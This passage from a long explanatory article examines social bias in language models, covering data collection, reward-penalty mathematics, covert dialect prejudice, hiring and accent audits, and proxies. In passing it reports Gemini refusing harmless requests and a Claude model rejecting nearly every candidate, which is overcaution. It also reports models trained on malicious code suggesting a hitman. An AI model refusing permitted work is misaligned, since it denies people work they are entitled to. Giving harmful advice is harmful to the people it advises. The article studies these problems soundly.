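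These figures can't show which reviews were closer to the truth, because many employees wrote neither kind. Marinescu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 639 workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All were paid 20 cents, but some had to review their main employer and others could decline. Among people who had no special incentive, voluntary reviews averaged 0.6 stars lower than compulsory ones.

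The researchers also tried five incentives. Two of them, a 15-cent bonus and a request to consider how a review could help others, led more people to write reviews and made the voluntary ratings more like the compulsory ones.

People who stay silent can differ from those who speak up, and a small incentive can persuade some of them to contribute. The direction of the bias is harder to predict, since volunteers were slightly more positive than other reviewers on Glassdoor but much more negative in the Mechanical Turk experiment. A developer who had used one result to correct the other would have increased the bias. Choosing a star rating is also easier than arguing about politics, which may be why payments had a smaller effect in the Reddit experiment. Everyone on Mechanical Turk had already volunteered for paid surveys, so even the compulsory reviews came from people willing to answer questions.

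A developer could reach a wider range of people by inviting a random sample, as Ipsos did for its vaccination survey. It could pay them to write about ordinary subjects or to record the informal conversations that training data lacks. Palmer and Schneier mention a startup that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but they consider this a niche idea that would raise serious privacy concerns if done on a large scale.

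The cost depends on how much text a developer wants. An hour of conversation contains roughly 12,000 tokens, so matching 1 percent of Dolma 3's 6 trillion tokens would take about 5 million hours and cost $50 million at $10 an hour. The largest companies could afford that, but most universities could not. The later stage of Olmo 3's training uses only 100 billion tokens, and 1 percent of that would take about 83,000 hours and cost around $830,000. Each hour of recordings would probably have more effect at that stage, but nobody has shown how many hours it takes to change a model's opinions or manners.

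Consent is harder to get, because one caller can sell a recording of a phone call but can't consent for the others on the call, or for a third person whose illness or divorce they may discuss. Removing names doesn't solve this if the story still identifies someone. People who know that a company is listening may also avoid the subjects and tone that make private conversation different from public writing. Payment affects who takes part, since ten dollars an hour appeals more to some people than to others.

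Small languages also raise the question of who should control the text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend *data sovereignty*, the principle that communities should govern how others collect and use data about them. They also want developers to consult people about how a corpus represents them. A community might decide that outsiders shouldn't have its stories at all, and then its absence from the corpus wouldn't be a fault to correct.

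### Using models to fill the gaps

Having a model write the missing text is much cheaper. A developer could generate a thousand stories about nurses, half of whom are men, or equal numbers of essays for and against a policy. This works best when the developer knows what balance it wants and the model can write accurately about the subject.

Generated text works less well as a substitute for the views of people who never wrote anything. The generator has to infer those views from what other people wrote, so its output may contain the skew the developer wants to correct. A post-trained assistant would also make the people it simulates sound too much alike, as one did in Grief-Albert and colleagues' simulated interviews.

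Synthetic text can also carry the biases of the model that generated it. Trhlik and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus while keeping the meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, whereas deleting the sentences reduced it significantly. They suspect that Llama added some of its own biases. Keeping the meaning may also have preserved stereotypes. For example, a model could change "Women are too stupid to drive" to "Women often find driving difficult", which would pass a toxicity filter and teach much the same thing.

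*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a model can acquire another model's bias against a group from synthetic text that never mentions the group, so a developer can't rule out this bias by reading the text. They would have to test the model trained on it.

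## Training the model to answer differently

Developers can also leave the corpus as it is and correct the model in post-training. This is useful when a company finds a fault in a finished model, because a better corpus would help only if the company trained a new model on it.

Human raters, or a model applying written principles, choose between answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers diverge from those of the model they started with.

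The penalty helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Resnik notes that without it, training can produce gibberish that scores highly. But it preserves prejudice along with grammar, which is one reason he expects correction to fall short.

### How much a reward can change

The training program tries to maximize this quantity:

average reward − β × (relative entropy between the new model and the old one)

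Relative entropy is again the distance between two distributions, and β (beta) is its weight. Suppose a base model gives a stereotyped answer to a request 90 percent of the time and a neutral answer 10 percent of the time. The reward model gives the neutral answer 2.2 points and the stereotyped answer none, and β is 1.

| Stereotyped answers | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
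| 50% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 2.2 | 2.3 | −0.1 |

The total is highest when half of the answers are stereotyped. Eliminating the stereotype would earn the most reward, but the penalty would be so large that the total would be lower than for the uncorrected model.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the general solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

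The reward updates the old model the way evidence updates a prior belief. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the same solution holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as one for whether a math answer is correct.

In the example, the old odds of a stereotyped answer are 9 to 1. The correction divides them by exp(2.2), which is about 9, so the new odds are even. A stronger stereotype needs a larger reward:

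| Reward gap | Stereotyped answers, starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 2.2 β | 50% | 92% |
| 4.4 β | 10% | 55% |
| 6.8 β | 1% | 10% |

The gap depends on how much the raters agree. Developers usually design a reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 70 percent of raters prefer the neutral answer, the gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. With β at 0.1, that is 8.5 times β, and stereotyped answers fall from 90 percent to about 0.2 percent. A modest majority of raters can therefore almost eliminate a stereotype despite the penalty.

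If the raters are evenly split because they find the answers equally good, the gap is zero and the model still gives the stereotyped answer 90 percent of the time. If 52 percent of them slightly prefer the stereotyped answer, perhaps because it sounds more natural, that rises to 95 percent.

This solution describes ideal training, in which the program finds the best possible model. Real training stops earlier. It also adjusts internal numbers that the model uses for many requests, so a correction can spread to cases that no rater saw, where it may help or harm.

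### Faults that a rater can't see

Raters who compare two answers to the same request can miss discrimination, because it is often a difference between answers to different requests. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to summarize messages from prospective tenants. The assistant describes one writer as "relaxed, may need reminders about rent", but would have called the same person "friendly and organized" if the message had been in standard English. A rater who sees only the first description has little reason to object to it.

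Instructions to raters can make this worse. OpenAI told people who rated an earlier model for harmfulness to look for such things as "abusive, threatening, or offensive language", according to Resnik, but the landlord's summary contains no such language.

Researchers distinguish *overt bias*, which appears in what a model writes about a named group, from *covert bias*, which appears only when a cue such as dialect implies the group. Raters can easily notice an insult to a named group, so post-training should reduce overt bias much more than covert bias.

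### Praise for a group and prejudice against its dialect

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later published. The researchers adapted a method that linguists had used since the 1960s, in which listeners hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They gave language models tweets in African American English and standard American English, and had them complete sentences of the form "A person who says ... tends to be".

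The researchers had a translation with the same meaning for 2,019 of the tweets. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation had "I am" in place of "I be". If a model gives "lazy" a higher probability after the first version than after the second, only the dialect can explain the difference. People who speak differently often discuss different things, so the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

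They then asked the models about African Americans directly. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human feedback, but not GPT-3. These were the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group and with its dialect:

| | African Americans, named | Writers of African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
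| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

On a scale from −2 to 2, the score for the overt adjectives rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The score for the covert ones hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The covert scores varied a lot from prompt to prompt, so the actual improvement could have been about half a point, but even that would be less than half of the overt improvement.

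Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. A simpler explanation, based on the training objective, is that raters marked down open insults and nothing discouraged the rest. The researchers suggest something similar when they write that developers filter out overt racism because they know about it, but have no measures against the covert kind. They also say that feedback "exacerbates" the gap between the two. The gap did widen, but because overt bias fell, with no clear sign that covert bias rose.

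Larger models showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice, even though they predicted African American English better. Understanding a dialect evidently doesn't prevent a model from linking it with bad character.

In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. For defendants convicted of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. No court decides cases this way, and dialect had as much influence as possible because there was no other evidence. But the models still had no legitimate reason to treat the two groups differently.

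Hofmann and colleagues also found that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in Americans, including in a 1933 study. This comparison is less fair than it looks because the earlier studies recorded what people were willing to say about a named group, while the models were tested indirectly. A fairer comparison would test people with the same tweets the models were given.

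### Later tests of dialect

All the models in that study are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs of tweets to test three newer post-trained models: Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI. Each model rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

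When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard version got better ratings on almost every trait. The researchers measured each gap with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The value was between 0.59 and 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was, and below 0.2 for determination.

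The largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are partly judgments about the writing. A model could rate an informal tweet as less sophisticated without assuming anything about its author's character. The gaps for intelligence and rudeness are harder to explain this way.

Putting the two tweets side by side made the bias worse. DeepSeek's effect sizes grew by 52 percent on average, and the other two models' gaps also widened on most traits. Raters could see this kind of bias, because both scores appear in one answer. Post-training may have left it in place because few such requests came up, or because raters also thought the standard version was better written.

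Some evidence suggests that reward models share this preference. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and in the English typical of white Americans. The models often scored the African American English version lower, and their predictions of human preferences were on average 4 percentage points less accurate for it. A developer who used one of these models to correct dialect bias would be relying on scores that are themselves biased.

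Kondapally and colleagues also tried naming the dialect in the prompt, which should reduce bias if post-training reliably suppresses overt bias. The labels reduced the bias of Llama and DeepSeek when they rated tweets separately. In side-by-side comparisons, however, DeepSeek and the OpenAI model showed larger gaps with the labels than without them.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested whether models reproduce the stereotypes that Germans hold about dialect speakers, both when a dialect is named and when it is used. According to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), the study covered seven regional varieties and ten models. Here too, the models showed bias. They linked dialects with negative traits, more strongly when the prompt named the dialect.

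These results show that post-training does not always fix bias against named groups. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the later studies named a way of speaking. Raters who would reject an insult to Black Americans may not object to a low score for a text labeled as dialect, and probably few have ever had to judge a remark about the Bavarian dialect.

Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate the effects of race and social prestige on how AI models judge language. Earlier comparisons used African American English and standard American English, which differ in both. Abdullah and Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Most speakers of both are Black Nigerians, but the standard variety has more prestige. If models judged Pidgin much more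 harshly than Nigerian Standard English, race alone couldn't explain the difference.

Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties, and tested ten models whose weights anyone can download. They had the models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate to check whether bias changes as a relationship gets closer. They took more than half a million measurements of words such as "reliable" and "shady" and found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

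Ordinary tests miss some of this bias, but not all of it. In Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), an interview with both researchers, Abdullah says they will miss it because it lies in the probabilities of words and not in the text a model finally produces. Kondapally and colleagues did find cases where Llama gave two tweets similar scores but put more probability on low scores for the one in African American English. A difference like that affects nobody if the software always picks the most likely score and both tweets get a 3, but it matters if the software samples from the probabilities or uses them to rank people. They also found plenty of bias in the scores themselves, which an ordinary test with matched texts would catch.

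### Word associations after post-training

Besides dialect, researchers can use word associations to look for bias that raters miss. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025, Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. This psychological test was also behind the earlier research on word embeddings. The researchers gave a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words about careers and families, and told it to put one of the names next to each word.

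The score is the share of career words paired with Ben, plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. It is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 if the pairings are balanced and −1 if every pairing goes against the stereotype. Models that showed little bias on standard tests still made stereotyped pairings. They showed significant bias in the expected direction on 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

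Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models. They used only the 15 stereotypes that had shown bias before, so their averages are probably higher than they would be for all 21. They ran each test 50 times with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and 50 times without it.

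| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A score of 0.59 means Claude chose the stereotyped pairing about 79 percent of the time. Reasoning reduced this to 59 percent, where 50 would be balanced. OpenAI's models also improved a lot, but that comparison was between two different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Gemini and Llama showed no significant improvement.

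Reasoning helped most with the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, then with the one linking men with careers and women with families. It helped least with skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, while the stereotype about guilt is hard to mistake for anything else. This fits the idea that training corrects the biases people recognize.

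They also tested words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. For example, "cause" often appears with "damage" or "illness", and "restore" with "health" or "peace". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, so it seems to affect social stereotypes in particular, not everything a model learned from word patterns. Reasoning may help the models handle stereotypes better in general, or only in tasks that resemble a well-known test of bias.

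The word test has its own weakness, because the model must put a name next to every word and cannot answer that neither name fits. A person with no prejudice might pair Julia with "kitchen" because that seems to be the expected answer. The scores are better evidence that the associations survive post-training than that a model would act on them.

Another approach compares a model's associations with its own assessment of them. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) had models do an association task and then reflect on the bias in their answers. It found that explicit and implicit bias often differed, as *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, and that methods for reducing explicit bias may not change the implicit associations.

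### Correction that goes too far

A reward can also change answers that were already right. This happened in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers for users who had asked for German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while it worked on the problem. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior Google executive, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

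A request for "a picture of a doctor" leaves the person's ethnicity open, so showing a range of people is reasonable, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 mostly determines the person's ethnicity. The correction extended to the second kind of request and produced an error that the corpus alone would probably not have caused.

Over-correction can also affect moral judgments. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether certain acts would be acceptable if they prevented a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. It agreed with a woman using violence against a man to prevent the apocalypse but disagreed with a man using violence against a woman. The difference didn't appear for torture, which is less central to debates about gender equality, or when they asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations.

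Fulgu and Capraro interpret this as a side effect of efforts to make the model inclusive. That would explain why the gap appeared for abuse and not for torture. But many people also consider violence against women worse, so the model could have learned the difference from its pretraining data. Testing the matching base model would help separate the two explanations.

Companies have since replaced the models in both examples, but newer models still treat groups unequally, and some of this may be over-correction. For example, the small Olmo 3 model that Gadhia and colleagues tested already overrepresented women compared with labor statistics, and post-training widened the gap. Someone who wanted to counter the old image of a male workforce might still prefer the result.

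*FairStress*, a test the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2026, can detect unequal treatment in either direction. In each of its 300 scenarios, a model chooses between two people, such as two patients who need the last dose of a drug. The test then adds an argument for one of them, for example that a senior leader prefers that person or that people from that person's group have often been overlooked. A matching version makes the same argument for the other person. An over-corrected model might change its choice more readily when the argument favors someone from a minority group, and an under-corrected one when it favors someone from a majority group.

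When a scenario gave no information about identity, the models behaved almost the same in both versions. The more explicitly a scenario stated people's identities, the less evenly the models responded to the same arguments. Ai2 tested models from several companies, including Claude and GPT models, and also found differences in their internal activity. A model can therefore make the same first choice for both groups but be more easily persuaded to change it for one group than for the other.

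Ai2 treats any such difference as unfair, but acknowledges that this is one of several definitions of fairness. Someone who thinks past discrimination should count might want a model to give that argument more weight when it favors a minority candidate.

### Instructions in the prompt

A user or company that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions at almost no cost, but the results are mixed. Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate both dialects fairly and without bias. This reduced bias in side-by-side comparisons and, for several traits, when the models rated tweets separately, sometimes more than extra training did. But the effect varied with the wording and between runs.

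Apsel and Jones got Llama 3.3 to reason by instructing it to think step by step, and its average score barely changed, from 0.462 to 0.461. Claude's score fell by 0.41 when they turned on its built-in reasoning. Instructions may work only as well as the training behind them, because a model needs to have learned which generalizations to avoid before extra steps can help it avoid them.

*Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking a model that question after it answers. In a trial on Bai and colleagues' word task, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings. This could help a person who is willing to reconsider a decision, but not software that acts on the first answer. A model that correctly describes a bias may also repeat it in the next task.

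How a company organizes a task can matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. Since side-by-side comparison made dialect bias worse, an employer could have a model score each application separately and then compare the scores. That would leave some bias, but probably less than having the model compare two applicants directly.

Prompts can also undo a correction. In FairStress, arguments only a sentence or so long made some models abandon well-supported choices, so a rule that can be strengthened by adding one line to a prompt may be just as easy to weaken.

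### Whether suppressed bias comes back

Resnik compares correcting a language model to squeezing a balloon, which bulges in one place when pressed in another. He argues that nobody can see how changing some of a model's learned connections affects the rest.

He cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write malicious computer code. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The experiment shows that training on a narrow task can have wide and unexpected effects. But training a model to avoid one stereotype could, by the same reasoning, also weaken others, so the experiment doesn't show that bias shifts elsewhere when developers suppress it.

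The training objective also doesn't imply that reducing prejudice in answers to one request will increase it in answers to others. Making one answer less likely makes other answers to the same request more likely, but those can be harmless. There is no reason to think a model contains a fixed amount of bias in the way a balloon contains a fixed amount of air.

Hofmann and colleagues' results, which Resnik cites, are consistent with overt bias falling while covert bias stayed roughly the same. Among these studies, the result closest to bias falling in one place and rising in another comes from Kondapally and colleagues, who tried to reduce bias with further training. They trained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. When Llama rated tweets separately, the gaps shrank for about half of the traits and grew for several others.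 In side-by-side comparisons, the changes were smaller and just as inconsistent.

Other evidence suggests that stereotypes often persist, as they did when researchers tested a small Olmo 2 model during post-training. The reductions in Claude and the OpenAI models are more encouraging, especially since Apsel and Jones tested for associations that earlier post-training had failed to remove. But these reductions depend on reasoning that a user or company can turn off, and without it Claude had the highest score of the models tested. Training had changed how the model arrived at an answer, but much of the association could still affect its answers.

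Resnik also asks how anyone would know that no deeper problem remained after the next round of corrections. No set of tests can rule that out, so this part of his argument can't be refuted. It is a good reason to distrust a general claim that a model is unbiased, but it gives little reason to think that a particular correction has failed.

Corrections can also go out of date. Resnik notes that during the Depression, Americans looked down on people who wore glasses, a prejudice that would now seem strange. Raters can only object to prejudices they recognize, and a model may stay in use after norms change.

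His worry is easier to address when an organization knows who will use its system and for what. Orji recommends that any organization offering a language model to the public first test it on the dialects its users speak. A housing company could do this with a few hundred matched messages from applicants, and would learn more about how its own tenants are treated than it would by asking the model about African Americans.

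## Discrimination in decisions about people

A housing company runs a *paired audit* when it sends its assistant matched messages that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name or a dialect, and compares the results. Economists used paired audits on human employers long before anyone used them on software. In one study from two decades ago, described by ZME Science, they sent employers in Boston and Chicago thousands of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Applications with typically white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A more recent study of 83,000 applications found a gap of about 10 percent.

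### A worked example

Suppose an employer gives a language model 1,000 real CVs twice, once under typically white names and once under typically Black names, with these results:

| | Recommended under the Black name | Rejected under the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended under the white name | 230 | 70 |
| Rejected under the white name | 30 | 670 |

The model recommends 300 of the 1,000 CVs under white names and 260 under Black names, a gap of 4 percentage points. The name changes the result for 100 CVs, of which the model recommends 70 only under the white name and 30 only under the Black name. If its answers varied at random, those 100 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 audits.

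The uncertainty of the gap depends on *b* and *c*, the two counts of CVs whose result changed, and on the number of CVs, *n*:

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error here is about 1 percentage point, so going two standard errors in each direction gives a range of 2 to 6 points for the true gap. If the employer had used different CVs for the two sets of names, the range would have been about twice as wide, and the same gap would have been hard to tell from zero.

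American regulators use a rough test called the four-fifths rule, which flags a hiring process when one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. In this example the ratio is 87 percent (260/300), so the rule would not flag the model, even though changing the name changed the result for one CV in ten.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither regulations nor the scientific literature give much guidance on how to conduct these audits. Auditors choose the names, prompts and tasks themselves, and these choices can change the result.

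### Audits that disagree

The best-known audit of language models found a strong preference for white men's names. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington made over three million comparisons by pairing 554 real CVs, under different names, with more than 500 job listings, according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026). The University of Washington reports that the three models favored white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names 11 percent of the time, and that they never favored Black men's names over white men's.

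Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models can favor Black job candidates over white ones. They had models decide whether to interview candidates for technology jobs, and every prompt included one of four instructions to avoid bias. With a short prompt, the racial gaps were small. They then added realistic details, such as Meta's name, an office location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CVs. For Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favored women over men, though usually by less.

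Other audits found smaller or mixed effects. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues (2025) that found gaps of only 1 to 2 percent, and another study that found a bias against men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a study in which the biases of five leading models depended on the combination of race and gender. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study, found that a model gave very little weight to gender or ethnicity when it scored candidates.

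Training on prejudiced text would be expected to bias models against Black applicants, so the preference for them needs another explanation. Post-training may have over-corrected the models, as it seems to have done with Gemini's pictures of soldiers. The anti-bias instructions may also have contributed, since every realistic prompt included one. In either case, a rejected white applicant could fairly complain of discrimination. A model could also prefer Black applicants' names and still have the covert bias against African American English described earlier, so the same applicant might gain from their name and lose from the way they write.

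### Why the results conflict

The audits used different models, but even a single model can give conflicting results. When Karvonen and Marks let the three commercial models reason before they answered, the bias in the Meta scenario disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (For that test the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude, because the newer one rejected nearly everybody.)

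The wording of the job advertisement can also affect which candidates a model favors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favor non-white candidates over white ones, while coded language about "cultural fit" led some to favor white candidates. Karvonen and Marks had suspected a similar effect, so they removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, but the preference for Black and female candidates hardly changed. Inclusive wording may therefore strengthen a bias in some models without being its only cause.

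Another difference is whether the model ranks candidates or scores them. In a ranking, a tiny preference can decide every close comparison. A model that gave the same CV 80.1 points under a white name and 80.0 under a Black name would favor the white name every time, although the CV would pass a threshold of 70 under either name. The 85 percent figure measures how often the models preferred white names, but not by how much. Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison increases dialect bias, which suggests that ranking can also strengthen the preference itself.

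The number of places matters as well. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's bias lowers one group's average by 2 points:

| Share of all applicants selected | Favored group | Other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 1.27% | 0.75% | 0.59 |

The bias is the same in both rows. An auditor who looked at the difference in selection rates would think the bias had almost vanished when only 1 percent got through, because the difference falls from 8 points to half a point. One who used the four-fifths rule would pass the first process and flag the second.

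### Judging an accent

A University of Washington study, described in *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), tested how models from Google and OpenAI scored spoken interviews and tests. The models gave Americans and Britons higher marks than people from China and Nigeria, although all the speakers read the same words aloud.

Having speakers read the same script works like sending out identical CVs, because their words can't explain a difference in scores. It controls for less than changing only the name on a CV does, because the speakers may also differ in fluency or microphone quality. An English test may reasonably measure how easy someone is to understand, but a job interview should not score the same answer differently because of a Nigerian accent.

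Two other studies found weaker effects in tasks that resemble hiring or advice. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' responses varied with a speaker's accent. In a check with recordings of 24 speakers, the average score was 1.97 when the models reviewed job candidates and 8.25 when they gave advice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of advice that speech models gave to people with different accents. The models were equally polite to everyone in 88 percent of comparisons. One model was noticeably less helpful to speakers with an Eastern European accent than to those with a Southern British one, but in a ranking that combined all the models, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

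These studies measured different behavior. A numerical score forces a model to express even a slight preference for or against the speaker, which a written review or reply could leave out. The Washington result is therefore more of a concern for an employer that uses such scores, even if the model's written comments seem fair.

### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

Most audits look for prejudices that society already has. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether models would form new ones, using a game adapted from psychology experiments on people.

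The player advises the mayor of a fictional city where four unfamiliar groups live, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player picks an applicant for a job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, from four candidates, one from each group. The player learns at once whether the hire succeeded and tries to get as many successes as possible. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

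Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, 30 times for each way of prompting them. They sorted the jobs into four classes and measured how strongly a player steered each group toward particular classes:

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs

A group's entropy, in bits, is 2 if its jobs are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 0 if they are all in one. The index is therefore 0 when every group gets an even mix of jobs and 2 when each group gets jobs from only one class. Random assignment gives an index of 0.25, because about ten jobs per group rarely divide evenly by chance.

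| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on a standard test of social bias tended to do worse in the game, so reducing familiar stereotypes in a model doesn't ensure that it will avoid new ones.

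### Too little exploration

The sorting comes from a common problem in learning by trial and error. A decision-maker can *exploit* what has worked before or *explore* an option it knows less about. It learns more by exploring but risks a failure now.

The 40 rounds include ten vacancies in each class of job. Suppose a player happens to choose a Tufa for the first vacancy as a doctor or similar professional, and changes group only after a failure. The chance that the first nine hires all succeed is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. If they do, Tufas fill all ten vacancies. The player then has good evidence that Tufas succeed in these jobs, but none about the other groups, who would have done just as well.

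In this version of the game, the sorting doesn't reduce the player's success, because every group is equally able. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the groups different chances of success, from 75 to 90 percent depending on the job. After 40 rounds, the two models they tested identified the best of the four groups for a type of job 26.3 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. An employer that relied on such a model would treat people unfairly and also miss better candidates.

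The models can't have learned from the web that Tufas make good doctors. In most cases the sorting also differed from run to run, so a group that became doctors in one might become janitors in another. Claude Sonnet 4's direct answers were more consistent between runs, which suggests that the groups' names or the order of the list somewhat influenced them. Training may still have made a model reluctant to explore. But removing every prejudiced sentence from the corpus wouldn't stop it from generalizing too quickly from its first few hires, so unbiased training text would not be enough to prevent discrimination by a system that learns from its own decisions.

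The game is much simpler than real hiring. The models were told only each applicant's group, and they got the result immediately, while an employer may wait a year to see whether somebody is good at a job. When Wu and colleagues moved the game to refugee resettlement and included each person's age and education, most models sorted people less by ethnicity. Adding hair color and tattoos reduced this sorting less. A screening tool that keeps no memory of earlier applicants can't develop this bias, so the finding matters most for AI agents that remember their earlier decisions.

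Raising the temperature made little difference, and neither did step-by-step reasoning in most models. Telling the models to be fair worked only sometimes. Adding diversity to the goal that the model was trying to maximize worked best, and made nearly every model except Gemini spread jobs more evenly than random assignment. But an American employer that rewarded its software for considering applicants' race could be breaking discrimination law. The same reward can also reduce the number of successful hires if some groups actually perform better in particular jobs. Advancing a few applicants at random would be another way to explore, and the software wouldn't need data on anyone's group.

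### Why hiding the group isn't enough

A simpler idea is to remove names, photographs and anything else that identifies an applicant's group. This often fails because other details act as *proxies*, features that reveal group membership without stating it. Even weak proxies can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose one applicant in ten belongs to some group, so the odds are 1 to 9. An applicant's postcode, school and club are each three times as common among members as among others, and independent of one another. Together they multiply the odds by 27, to 3 to 1, which is a 75 percent chance that the applicant is a member.

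Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. According to The AI Downside, which cites Reuters, Amazon tried to neutralize those signals but dropped the project because it couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't find others.

Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous CVs. Some CVs listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, so race may not be the whole explanation, but a correction that targeted race reduced the gap.

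An employer could also delete the college from a CV, but it may be relevant to the job. The same is true of much else in the CV, so removing every possible proxy would leave little to judge applicants by.

### Erasing the group inside the model

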